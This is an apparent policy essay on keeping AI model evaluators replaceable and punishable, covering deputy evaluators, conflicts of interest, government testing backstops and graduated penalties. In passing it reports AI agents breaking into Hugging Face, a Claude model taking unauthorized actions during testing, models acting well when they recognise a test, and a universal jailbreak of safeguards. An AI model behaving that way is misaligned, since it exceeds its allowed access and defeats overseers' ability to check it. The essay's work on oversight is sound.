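An authority could make a halt more believable by setting the terms of relief in advance. For example, it could promise a 30-day extension only to developers that already had a second evaluator under contract and had rehearsed the handover. Developers that had paid for a standby evaluator would then have a reason to oppose leniency for competitors that hadn't.

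## Several qualified evaluators for each developer

An evaluator is replaceable only if another organization could do the same work for the same developer in time. A developer can have four evaluators under contract and still be unable to do without any of them if each tests for a different danger.

### Four ways to use several evaluators

Developers usually divide the work by specialty, as OpenAI did for its outside tests of GPT-5. This covers more risks than a single evaluator could, and nobody pays for the same test twice. But it makes interruptions more likely. If each of four specialists has a 5% chance of suspension in a given year, independently of the others, the developer has a 19% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). Losing one specialist would leave fewer required tests undone than losing a lone evaluator, but it would still leave some.

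Two evaluators can instead run the same test without seeing each other's results. If one turns out to have cheated, the other's result still stands, and nobody has to wait for a replacement. But this costs about twice as much and ties up twice as many experts.

A cheaper version is to give each developer a lead evaluator and a deputy. The lead does the whole job, while the deputy passes the security checks, learns the developer's systems and repeats a small random sample of the lead's tests. Suppose the lead runs 50 tests and does ten of them carelessly. A deputy that repeats five has a 69% chance of picking at least one careless test. It might not recognize the carelessness, but this would still be a big improvement, because outsiders can rarely check an evaluation at all. The deputy can take over the whole job only if someone pays for it to keep staff free.

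Under rotation, evaluators take turns with a developer, perhaps a year at a time. The previous evaluator still knows the developer's staff and systems, so it could return sooner than a new evaluator could start. But that knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the previous evaluator may be busy with its next client. If three evaluators rotate among three developers and an authority excludes one of the evaluators, the other two may know its developer well but have no time to take on the work.

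### OpenAI's four assessors

Under agreements of November 2026, four assessors will work inside OpenAI, each on a different task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's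 own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have separate tasks, but their skills overlap. Apollo and METR both look for models that work against their developers. Apollo also has to judge whether strong tests bring out such behavior, which is close to Transluce's question. If an authority excluded METR, Apollo's team could probably learn to search the same training run. Goodfire may be harder to replace because it uses its own software platform, although Transluce also studies models' internal computations. The public would probably lose the least if Goodfire left, since it reports mainly to OpenAI.

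Access is a bigger obstacle than skill. Transluce will see a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI will decide whether it sees more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

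An evaluator's publication terms also matter. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce took over METR's search of a training run under the same terms, it might have to withhold much of what it found from the public, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the unredacted findings.

So OpenAI would have to renegotiate before any of the four could take over another's work. That would still be faster than bringing in a newcomer, because each has already negotiated with OpenAI once. OpenAI is therefore partway to having deputies, apparently without planning it. But the four have little time to spare. Apollo's six people equal about a third of the staff it had at the start of 2026, and Transluce's pilot ends in January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment early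 in 2027 but haven't settled the details.

### One evaluator inside two developers

Anthropic gives one evaluator, METR, much more access than the others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, while SecureBio and Accenture get less access and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

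SecureBio specializes in biological risks, so it couldn't replace METR, but Accenture might. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture's work will include tests of safeguards and alignment assessments, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This overlaps with what METR does, but Accenture would have to catch up on whatever METR had seen with its wider access. It would also need tests it could run, because access alone won't enable it to carry out a test that only METR knows how to do. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

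METR now works inside both companies. This gives OpenAI some redundancy, because METR's skills are close to Apollo's, but it gives Anthropic none. It also creates a shared weakness, because if the two companies lost METR, both would have to look for a replacement in the same small pool at the same time.

METR may not be able to move people freely between the two companies either. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment to keep information from competitors, the most obvious of which is OpenAI. It would probably not want a METR employee to go straight from its offices to OpenAI's.

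Sharing evaluators would help more if each evaluator backed up the other. Suppose METR led evaluations at Anthropic with Apollo as its deputy, and Apollo led at OpenAI with METR as its deputy. An authority could exclude either one, and the other would already know both developers. Without spare staff, the remaining evaluator could do only half of the combined work, but if METR alone had served both developers, excluding it would stop all of the work.

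### How conflicts of interest shorten the list

A competent evaluator may still be unsuitable for a particular developer, most obviously because it depends on that developer for income. Accenture as a whole is far below the 10% and 15% fee thresholds that Brundage and colleagues discuss, but its subsidiary Faculty is much smaller. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, an average of at least $200 million a year each. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture. If much of it does, Anthropic could be one of Faculty's largest clients while providing only a small share of Accenture's income, and an authority would have to decide which company's income to count.

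Donations are harder to judge. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and Transluce took nothing from the developers themselves. The thresholds concern fees from one client, so they don't strictly apply to gifts from many individuals. Still, 32% is more than twice the higher threshold, and the Anthropic donors probably own shares in the company. An authority might reasonably accept Transluce as an evaluator of OpenAI but not of Anthropic. OpenAI could also object that its rival's employees pay for so much of Transluce's work.

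Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce holds no shares in developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners might still hope for a better offer.

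Former jobs and personal ties caused a public dispute about METR in September 2026. METR had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Curi reported that a lead investigator was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

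That is a good answer about the investigation, but METR has since become one of OpenAI's assessors. The investigator should presumably stay out of that work, or METR should at least explain publicly why there is no conflict.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that its shared offices host some of those employees. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, which explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless.

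An authority can keep more evaluators available by excluding individuals with conflicts of interest instead of their whole organizations. If one member of a six-person team has a conflict, recusal leaves five people to do the evaluation, while disqualifying the organization leaves none. But recusal won't work if the whole staff has conflicts, or if the conflicted person is the only one who can do the test.

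Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols include one. A long waiting period would exclude some of the people who best understand current models, so an authority that wants both strict independence and several qualified evaluators may not get both until the field grows.

### Whether two evaluators catch more than one

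In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defense of duplication, in reply to reformers of American government who regarded overlapping agencies as waste. He argued that a system can be much more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts don't fail together. He described a flight on which the rudder failed and the pilot landed safely using the plane's other features.

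Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they both miss it 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. If the same faults defeat both of them, they both miss it 20% of the time and the second evaluator adds nothing. For cases in between, with the same miss rate for each evaluator:

*chance both miss = (miss rate)² + correlation × miss rate × (1 − miss rate)*

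A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, so the second evaluator would still catch two-fifths of the faults that the first one missed.

Evaluators' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. A model that recognizes a test might behave well for both evaluators, and Apollo Research lists this awareness as a weakness of testing only a finished model. Shared equipment can also cause the same failure in several places, as Irregular's misconfigured tests did for four developers. Evaluators that all use METR's Hawk software could take over from one another faster, but an error in Hawk could spoil all their results.

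Different teams seem to look for different things. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." Teams may also interpret the same evidence differently. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second evaluator's opinion would be useful there even if it had the same files as the first.

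Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less safe. The guards may all fail for the same reason, each may relax because others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A year earlier, Michael Ting had formally modeled the second problem, in which two agencies with the same task each have less reason to work hard because the other might do it. He found that duplication could help officials whose agencies didn't share their aims, but that it was unnecessary if even one agency's aims were close enough to theirs. By this reasoning, a second evaluator is worth more when the first cares mainly about its fees than when its staff already want to find every danger.

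If two evaluators' errors were independent, each could slacken until it missed 45% of faults, and the pair would still miss only about 20%, the same as one careful evaluator. With a correlation of 0.5, the benefit of the second evaluator would disappear once each missed about 31%. Moderate correlation and moderate shirking could therefore cancel the benefit together, even if neither would alone.

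If an authority excludes an evaluator for inventing results, an honest competitor can replace it even if both use the same methods and have the same blind spots. A replacement needs different methods mainly when the excluded evaluator's methods were at fault, because a competitor that shares them may deserve the same penalty.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

France has long required companies that publish consolidated accounts to have two audit firms, and Denmark required two for listed companies until 2005. The two firms in a joint audit divide the work, review each other's parts and sign one report. If one has to leave, the other already knows the company.

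Researchers have found little sign that joint audits improve quality. A 2013 review by Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence that they do, and some evidence that they cost more. Cédric Lesage and colleagues later studied what happened when Denmark stopped requiring joint audits, and found no link between joint audits and the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment. That part of profit is a crude measure of audit quality, so the studies could have missed a modest improvement.

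In 2014, Claus Holm and Frank Thinggaard reported that Danish companies that moved from joint audits to a single auditor paid less in the short term, but only if one firm had dominated the joint audit. They attributed this partly to bargaining power, so some of the saving may have come from a discount to win the client rather than from ending duplicated work.

Who the two auditors are also seems to matter. Jere Francis and colleagues found in 2009 that French companies with one of the four large firms in the pair inflated their profits less than companies with none, and that the difference was greater for companies with two. Better-run companies may choose larger auditors, so this doesn't prove that the pairing was the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that a weak deputy would add much to a strong lead. Similarly, Mingcherng Deng and colleagues showed in a 2014 theoretical model that pairing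 a large firm with a small one could lower audit quality because one firm relied on the other's effort.

None of these studies asked whether joint audits made regulators more willing to punish an audit firm, which is the benefit that matters most here. They do suggest that an AI authority shouldn't justify a second evaluator by promising much better testing. However, AI evaluators that test separately might do better than joint auditors, who mostly divide the work and have to agree on one report.

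### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

More choice also helps a developer that wants a favorable report. Suppose again that each evaluator misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, independently. If the developer has to publish reports from two evaluators, both will miss the fault only 4% of the time. If it can hire both in private and publish only the report it prefers, it will have a clean report 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). With four evaluators, this rises to 59%. More evaluators make testing safer only if the developer can't hide the reports it dislikes.

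Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. The terms could require a developer to register every evaluation before it starts and to disclose every result, with redactions where necessary. They could also require the authority's consent before a developer promotes the deputy, so that it can't use the promotion to replace a strict lead. Random assignment, which Anthropic has proposed, would go further.

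A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can also get an easier report, because it can leave out awkward subjects however strict the evaluator is. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose four areas for outside assessors and set seven principles for their work. The principles include time to fix findings before publication, which is sensible when a weakness could help an attacker.

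Some evaluators have negotiated a partial defense. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Readers will at least learn some of what the evaluators couldn't examine.

### The security cost of wider access

Every extra evaluator gives thieves another way to reach unreleased models. If each evaluator has an independent 3% chance of a serious leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak is 3% with one evaluator, 6% with two and 11% with four. Sagan made the same point about adding guards, any of whom might help a thief. Attackers have already stolen one of METR's access keys, though only for public models.

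Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company premises and equipment, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, but it lets a developer reject an investigator it fears and call the reason confidential. An independent body could do the security checks instead, and one clearance could then cover several developers.

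A deputy evaluator also needs less access than one that repeats every test. It can pass its checks, train on an older model and see only its sample of the current tests. The developer can keep the rest of the deputy's access switched off until an authority suspends the lead evaluator.

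## Government testing as a backstop

A public fallback is a government body that can carry out required tests when an authority suspends or removes a private evaluator. It could step in when a private deputy can't, either because the deputy relied on the same defective test as the evaluator or because its staff are busy. An authority could then exclude even a pivotal evaluator without letting untested models onto the market.

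Governments already do several things that resemble a backstop. Some test models routinely, which gives them the skills but not necessarily the time, because a team with a full schedule has to drop one model to take on another. A state office that only licenses evaluators, like the one in New York's bill, knows who is qualified but can't run a test. A government that hires contractors to do its testing may be relying on the same evaluator it wants to suspend.

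### What a public fallback needs

A government backstop needs, most of all, a legal right of access to models. If access is voluntary, a developer that has just lost its evaluator and would prefer a waiver to another test can refuse. The backstop also needs people who have tested a frontier model in recent months, because tests and methods go out of date quickly. It needs computing power, which the developer could supply, but the developer might then be able to watch what the testers were doing. Finally, the law has to accept the result of the government's tests. Otherwise a developer could pass them and still break the law by not hiring an auditor.

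None of the three best-known government bodies clearly has all four.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to access models | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| People and money | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | $10 million a year | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| Computing power | Priority use of public supercomputers | Unclear | Can make the developer provide enough |
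| Result satisfies a developer's duty | No national testing duty yet | No federal testing duty yet | Unclear |

### Britain: a strong team without legal powers

The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI uses 24 months of staff time. At that rate, 100 people could do at most 50 such projects a year, and far fewer alongside their research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October. Spread over three years, the money would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

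The institute can also work quickly. In April, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

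But Anthropic chose to give it that access. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told members of Parliament the same day that independent experts should be able to check developers, possibly from inside their laboratories. In that exchange, which Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne reminded him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham presented his ideas as the start of an international conversation, so for now a developer can still refuse the institute access.

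### The United States: many agreements, little money

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with most of the leading American developers. Insurance Journal reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the center test models before release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the White House accord, weren't in that group.

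These agreements can give testers extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both governments' testers models without safeguards, internal documents about how the safeguards worked, and direct access to the scores that its filters assigned to each exchange. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response. But Anthropic calls the work voluntary, so a developer that didn't want anyone to find such a weakness could decline to sign an agreement.

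The center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would write the center into law and authorize its funding. That would make the center more secure, but to serve as a backstop it would also need the power to require developers to hand over models for testing. The White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it.

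### The European Union: strong powers, few people

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three that can demand access to a model. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the office can test a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law when the information it has gathered isn't enough. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, the most serious dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

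The detailed rules go further than any voluntary agreement described so far. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), its source code, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity for that access and make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

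The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By the same arithmetic as for Britain, 36 people could do at most 18 projects the size of Apollo's in a year if they did nothing else. But they also have other work. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

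Article 92 of the EU AI Act is meant to let the AI Office investigate developers, and it doesn't say that the office's test would count as the independent external evaluation that the code of practice requires. If an authority suspended a developer's evaluator, the office could probably justify testing the model on the grounds of systemic risk, but the developer might still have to search for another private evaluator or claim the code's exemption. The Commission could settle this by stating in advance when the office's test would meet the code's requirement.

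### How the FAA took work back from Boeing

Every new American airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees issue these certificates on its behalf. In November 2019, while the 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes that killed 346 people, the FAA announced it would issue the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022, after a series of manufacturing defects. In September 2025 it returned part of the work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

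The FAA's ability to inspect aircraft itself clearly made this penalty easier to impose. Boeing lost a privilege, but airlines still got their aircraft. In 2023 Boeing delivered nearly 400 737s and more than 70 787s, so the FAA's inspectors evidently kept up. Because the FAA could do the work for as long as necessary, it could also return the privilege gradually.

However, the size of the FAA's staff limited the penalty. Boeing employees also do much of the checking of new designs on the agency's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking back all the certification work it had delegated to industry would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency left most of Boeing's authority in place. In 2022 it renewed that authority for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted, a mild sanction that required no extra inspectors.

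The government's inspections also missed a serious fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself. An inspector of the finished aircraft could hardly have seen that bolts behind a cabin wall were missing. Government testers who took over an AI evaluation in its last week might likewise see only the finished model and miss a problem in its training. After the accident the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. Its legal authority allowed it to impose that penalty, whether or not it could do Boeing's work.

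### How England gave up its public auditors

The Audit Commission, a government body, appointed the auditors of English local authorities and did about 70% of the audits with its own staff. The government handed that work to private firms in 2012 and closed the commission in 2015.

Private auditors then fell behind. Fees had dropped steeply, regulators wanted more work on each audit, and some firms lost interest. By the deadline in September 2023, auditors had finished the 2022–23 accounts of only five of 467 local bodies, and 918 audit opinions for that year and earlier years were outstanding. The government responded by setting dates by which auditors had to finish with whatever evidence they had. This in effect waived the audits of hundreds of local bodies, which received a disclaimed opinion, a statement that the auditor lacks the evidence to reach a view.

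In December 2024 ministers announced a new Local Audit Office, and the following April they confirmed that it would develop some public auditing capacity alongside the private firms. They planned to set up the office in autumn 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will make those firms easier to discipline.

The private market left little room for discipline. Six firms won the main contracts for audits from 2023–24 onward, and the largest, Grant Thornton, got about 36% of the work. If the others had no spare staff, the residual supply ratio without Grant Thornton was about 0.64. To exclude the firm, a regulator would have needed the other five to expand by more than half, in a market that had struggled to attract enough bids. The old public practice could have absorbed some of that work. But England's main trouble was late audits and reluctant firms, not misconduct, so its record isn't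 evidence that a regulator spared a bad auditor because no replacement existed. It does show how long a government can take to rebuild a capacity it has given up. More than 12 years passed between the outsourcing and the decision to bring some of the work back.

### Politics, pay and practice

A public fallback could be open to political pressure, as the US center's recent history suggests. The government hired a director, Collin Burns, in April and forced him out within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. The center has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House. Some people welcome the arrangement because it could bring the center more prominence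 and money, while critics worry that officials might soften its findings to please the industry.

Political independence matters especially for a fallback evaluator. Suppose a private evaluator reports that a politically favored company's model is dangerous, and the company complains until an authority suspends the evaluator. A fallback under political control could then replace the unwelcome finding with a favorable one. A law could make this harder by giving the fallback's director a fixed term, requiring a stated reason for dismissal and setting a deadline for publishing results. It could also prevent the fallback from deciding whether to suspend the evaluator whose work it would take over, and require that both sets of findings be published together. The UK's AI Security Institute listed an interim director on its website in June 2026, but by November it had two directors, who signed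 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Turnover alone need not damage a testing body if its work and publications continue.

Another obstacle is that governments pay less than developers. The British institute has still recruited a chief technology officer from OpenAI and senior scientists who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that early access to models and influence over policy make up for some of the difference. Job security may matter as much as salary. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic before he took the American post, and the way his appointment ended may discourage others from making a similar move.

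A public tester could also crowd out private evaluators by hiring their staff or offering free tests. If government tests were free, few developers would pay for private ones, and the fallback would gradually become the whole market. Charging developers at least the private price would reduce this risk, as would limiting the service to cases where an authority has suspended an evaluator or no suitable private one is available. England's experience suggests that removing the public competitor won't necessarily produce a healthy private market, though low fees probably had more influence there.

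Reliance on contractors is harder to avoid. Scale AI, a private company, published a chemistry test called DualChem in October through a partnership with the US center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Buying or sharing a test is sensible if government staff can run it and interpret the results themselves. If only the supplier can do that, suspending it would also disable the government testing meant as a fallback.

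The EU faces a similar problem with its outside experts. It can keep a standing list and appoint experts from it without a new competition, which would save time in an emergency. But when it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but not many experts will have both recent experience and few ties to developers.

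Finally, government testers who only wait for emergencies will lose their skills, but a full schedule of routine testing would leave them no time for emergencies. One solution is to give them work they can postpone, such as repeating a random sample of private evaluators' tests after a model's release. When an authority suspended an evaluator, they could put the sample aside for a month to cover for it. The team would also be useful in years when no evaluator needed replacing.

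### Who can penalize a government tester

A government tester can do bad work too, and a country will probably have only one. Excluding it would remove the fallback, so it too could become hard to sanction. In August, a Claude model took unauthorized actions during the UK institute's own testing, similar to the incidents in Irregular's tests, but no licensing body could suspend the institute for them. Ministers can replace the institute's leaders, and Parliament can question them or cut its budget. But a budget cut would punish the developers and the public who depend on the tests at least as much as the people responsible.

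Developers have a more immediate sanction, because in Britain and the United States they can stop sharing their models. Government testers therefore have some of the same reasons as private ones to stay on good terms with developers. Money can also create ties. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to a pledge of up to £200 million in AI model credits for a new British biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the same government will receive gifts from companies whose models it tests.

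The EU's rules for outside experts favor complaints from developers. The Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. It may also dismiss one if a developer proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, which include competence and the ability to work accurately. An expert could therefore lose the job over careless work, but the rules list no similar route for complaints from anyone else.

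Aviation has a better arrangement for learning from failure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA, concluded in 2025 that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the Alaska Airlines accident. The board can't fine the FAA or take away its powers, but it can publish what went wrong and recommend changes. A similar board for AI could investigate a government tester without shutting it down. Officials could still lose their jobs. Private evaluators could also repeat some of the government's tests, just as the government repeats theirs.

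### Whether institutes abroad could step in

Another country's institute might also take over when a government tester fails or has too much work. Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organizations. The Star lists Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes, so there are several candidates in principle.

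Government testing institutes would have little capacity to lend one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three institutes can each do ten units of testing a month and need nine for their own work. If one has to stop, the other two can cover only two of its nine units. An agreement to help one another would be much more useful if each institute could postpone some of its own work.

Foreign testers would have trouble getting access too. The United States might not let foreign officials study an American model's most dangerous abilities, particularly if the tests used classified information. Insurance Journal reported that the White House has already opposed a plan by Anthropic to expand access to Mythos. A foreign result might also have no legal force. A developer that owed an audit in Illinois could not be sure that a test by the British institute would count.

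Cooperation between governments would work best for checks that need no special permission, such as reviewing another institute's methods or repeating tests on a released model. Before testing an unreleased model, the two governments and the developer would have to agree on who could see it, where the testers would work and which country's law would recognize the result.

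## Graduated penalties

Spare capacity, deputy evaluators and government testers all make it easier to remove an evaluator. An authority that lacks them can still impose penalties that let the evaluator keep working. The best-known model for this is the enforcement pyramid, which the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a regulator starts at the base by explaining a rule's purpose and trying to persuade the firm to follow it. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and at the top it can bring criminal charges or revoke the firm's license.

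The regulator should rarely need its harshest penalties. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that taxpayers know an authority can use coercion but generally comply with persuasion and education. Intermediate penalties matter too, because if a regulator can only reprimand a firm or close it down, the firm may reasonably expect no more than a reprimand.

### Whether mild penalties need a severe one

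The pyramid seems to support two opposite conclusions for an authority that can't spare any of its evaluators. Graduated penalties might replace removal, because the authority can choose one it dares to use, or they might depend on removal, because a warning means little if nothing worse can follow.

Removal costs an evaluator more than a milder penalty, but the milder penalty can deter more if the authority is more likely to impose it. Suppose removal would cost an evaluator $10 million, but the authority would impose it in only 5% of proven cases. A ban on new work would cost the evaluator $1 million, and the authority would impose it in 80% of them. An evaluator with a proven fault would then expect to lose $500,000 from the threat of removal and $800,000 from the threat of the ban.

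But the ban can't deter a fault that is worth $2 million to the evaluator, even if detection is certain. Removal could, if the authority carried it out in more than a fifth of cases. Some mild penalties also need the evaluator's cooperation. If an evaluator refuses to admit a monitor, an authority that has no harsher penalty must accept the refusal. Graduated penalties can probably replace removal for small faults by cooperative evaluators, but they depend on the possibility of removal when an evaluator has a lot to gain or defies the authority.

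Braithwaite himself has narrowed the claim that a severe threat helps persuasion. His *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues showing that nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and does worse when a violent faction joins in. That is a good reason to doubt that the claim holds generally, but losing an accreditation isn't violence. Braithwaite also developed a pyramid of "networked escalation" for regulators that struggle to escalate alone. An AI authority could similarly ask donors, insurers and government buyers to act against an evaluator that it relied on too heavily to remove.

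### ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension

In 2006, Japan's Financial Services Agency imposed a penalty from near the top of the enforcement pyramid. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC, had audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company that overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three of the firm's auditors pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. On May 10, the agency ordered ChuoAoyama to stop most of its audit work for two months, although the financial community had expected a modest fine.

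The agency timed the suspension to start on July 1, after most Japanese companies had finished their annual reports and shareholder meetings. Japan's institute of accountants discouraged other firms from poaching clients. There still weren't enough auditors, or at least not enough that clients were willing to hire for two months. Skinner and Srinivasan found that 99 clients had no auditor during the suspension, although the law required them to have one at all times, and the agency apparently tolerated this.

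Skinner and Srinivasan followed about 2,400 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and could date the decisions of 453 ChuoAoyama clients. Of these, 99 waited, 199 hired a temporary auditor and came back, and 155 moved for good. About 50 of the 155 moved to Aarata, a new firm that PwC had set up with some of ChuoAoyama's staff and that the agency didn't suspend. PwC's listed clients in Japan, counting both firms, fell from 469 to 362.

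The clients that left PwC don't seem to have followed their audit partners to new firms. Japanese audit partners sign reports in their own names, and none of these clients had the same partner before and after the move. Doubts about quality are the most likely reason for leaving, but the suspension also made leaving easier, because clients had to look for another auditor anyway. Investors' reactions are less clear. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that the news significantly reduced the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients, while Skinner and Srinivasan found only a very small fall.

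ChuoAoyama, renamed Misuzu, closed in 2007, but its two-month suspension didn't close it by itself. No clients left between the end of the suspension and December 2006, when a second accounting scandal emerged at Nikko Cordial, another client. PwC announced two months later that Misuzu would close. The suspension probably left the firm less able to survive a second scandal.

A single suspension might put a small AI evaluator out of business. If the evaluator costs $500,000 a month to run and has $800,000 in the bank, a suspension that cuts off its income will exhaust its savings in about seven weeks.

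### Deloitte's censure

The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, began with a much milder penalty. In December 2007 it censured Deloitte, fined it $1 million and barred one former partner, who could ask to return after two years (PCAOB 2007). Some of Deloitte's managers had concluded that he shouldn't audit public companies, but the firm left him in charge of its 2003 audit of Ligand Pharmaceuticals, which it had rated riskier than normal. Ligand later cut its reported revenue for that year by about $59 million, or 52%.

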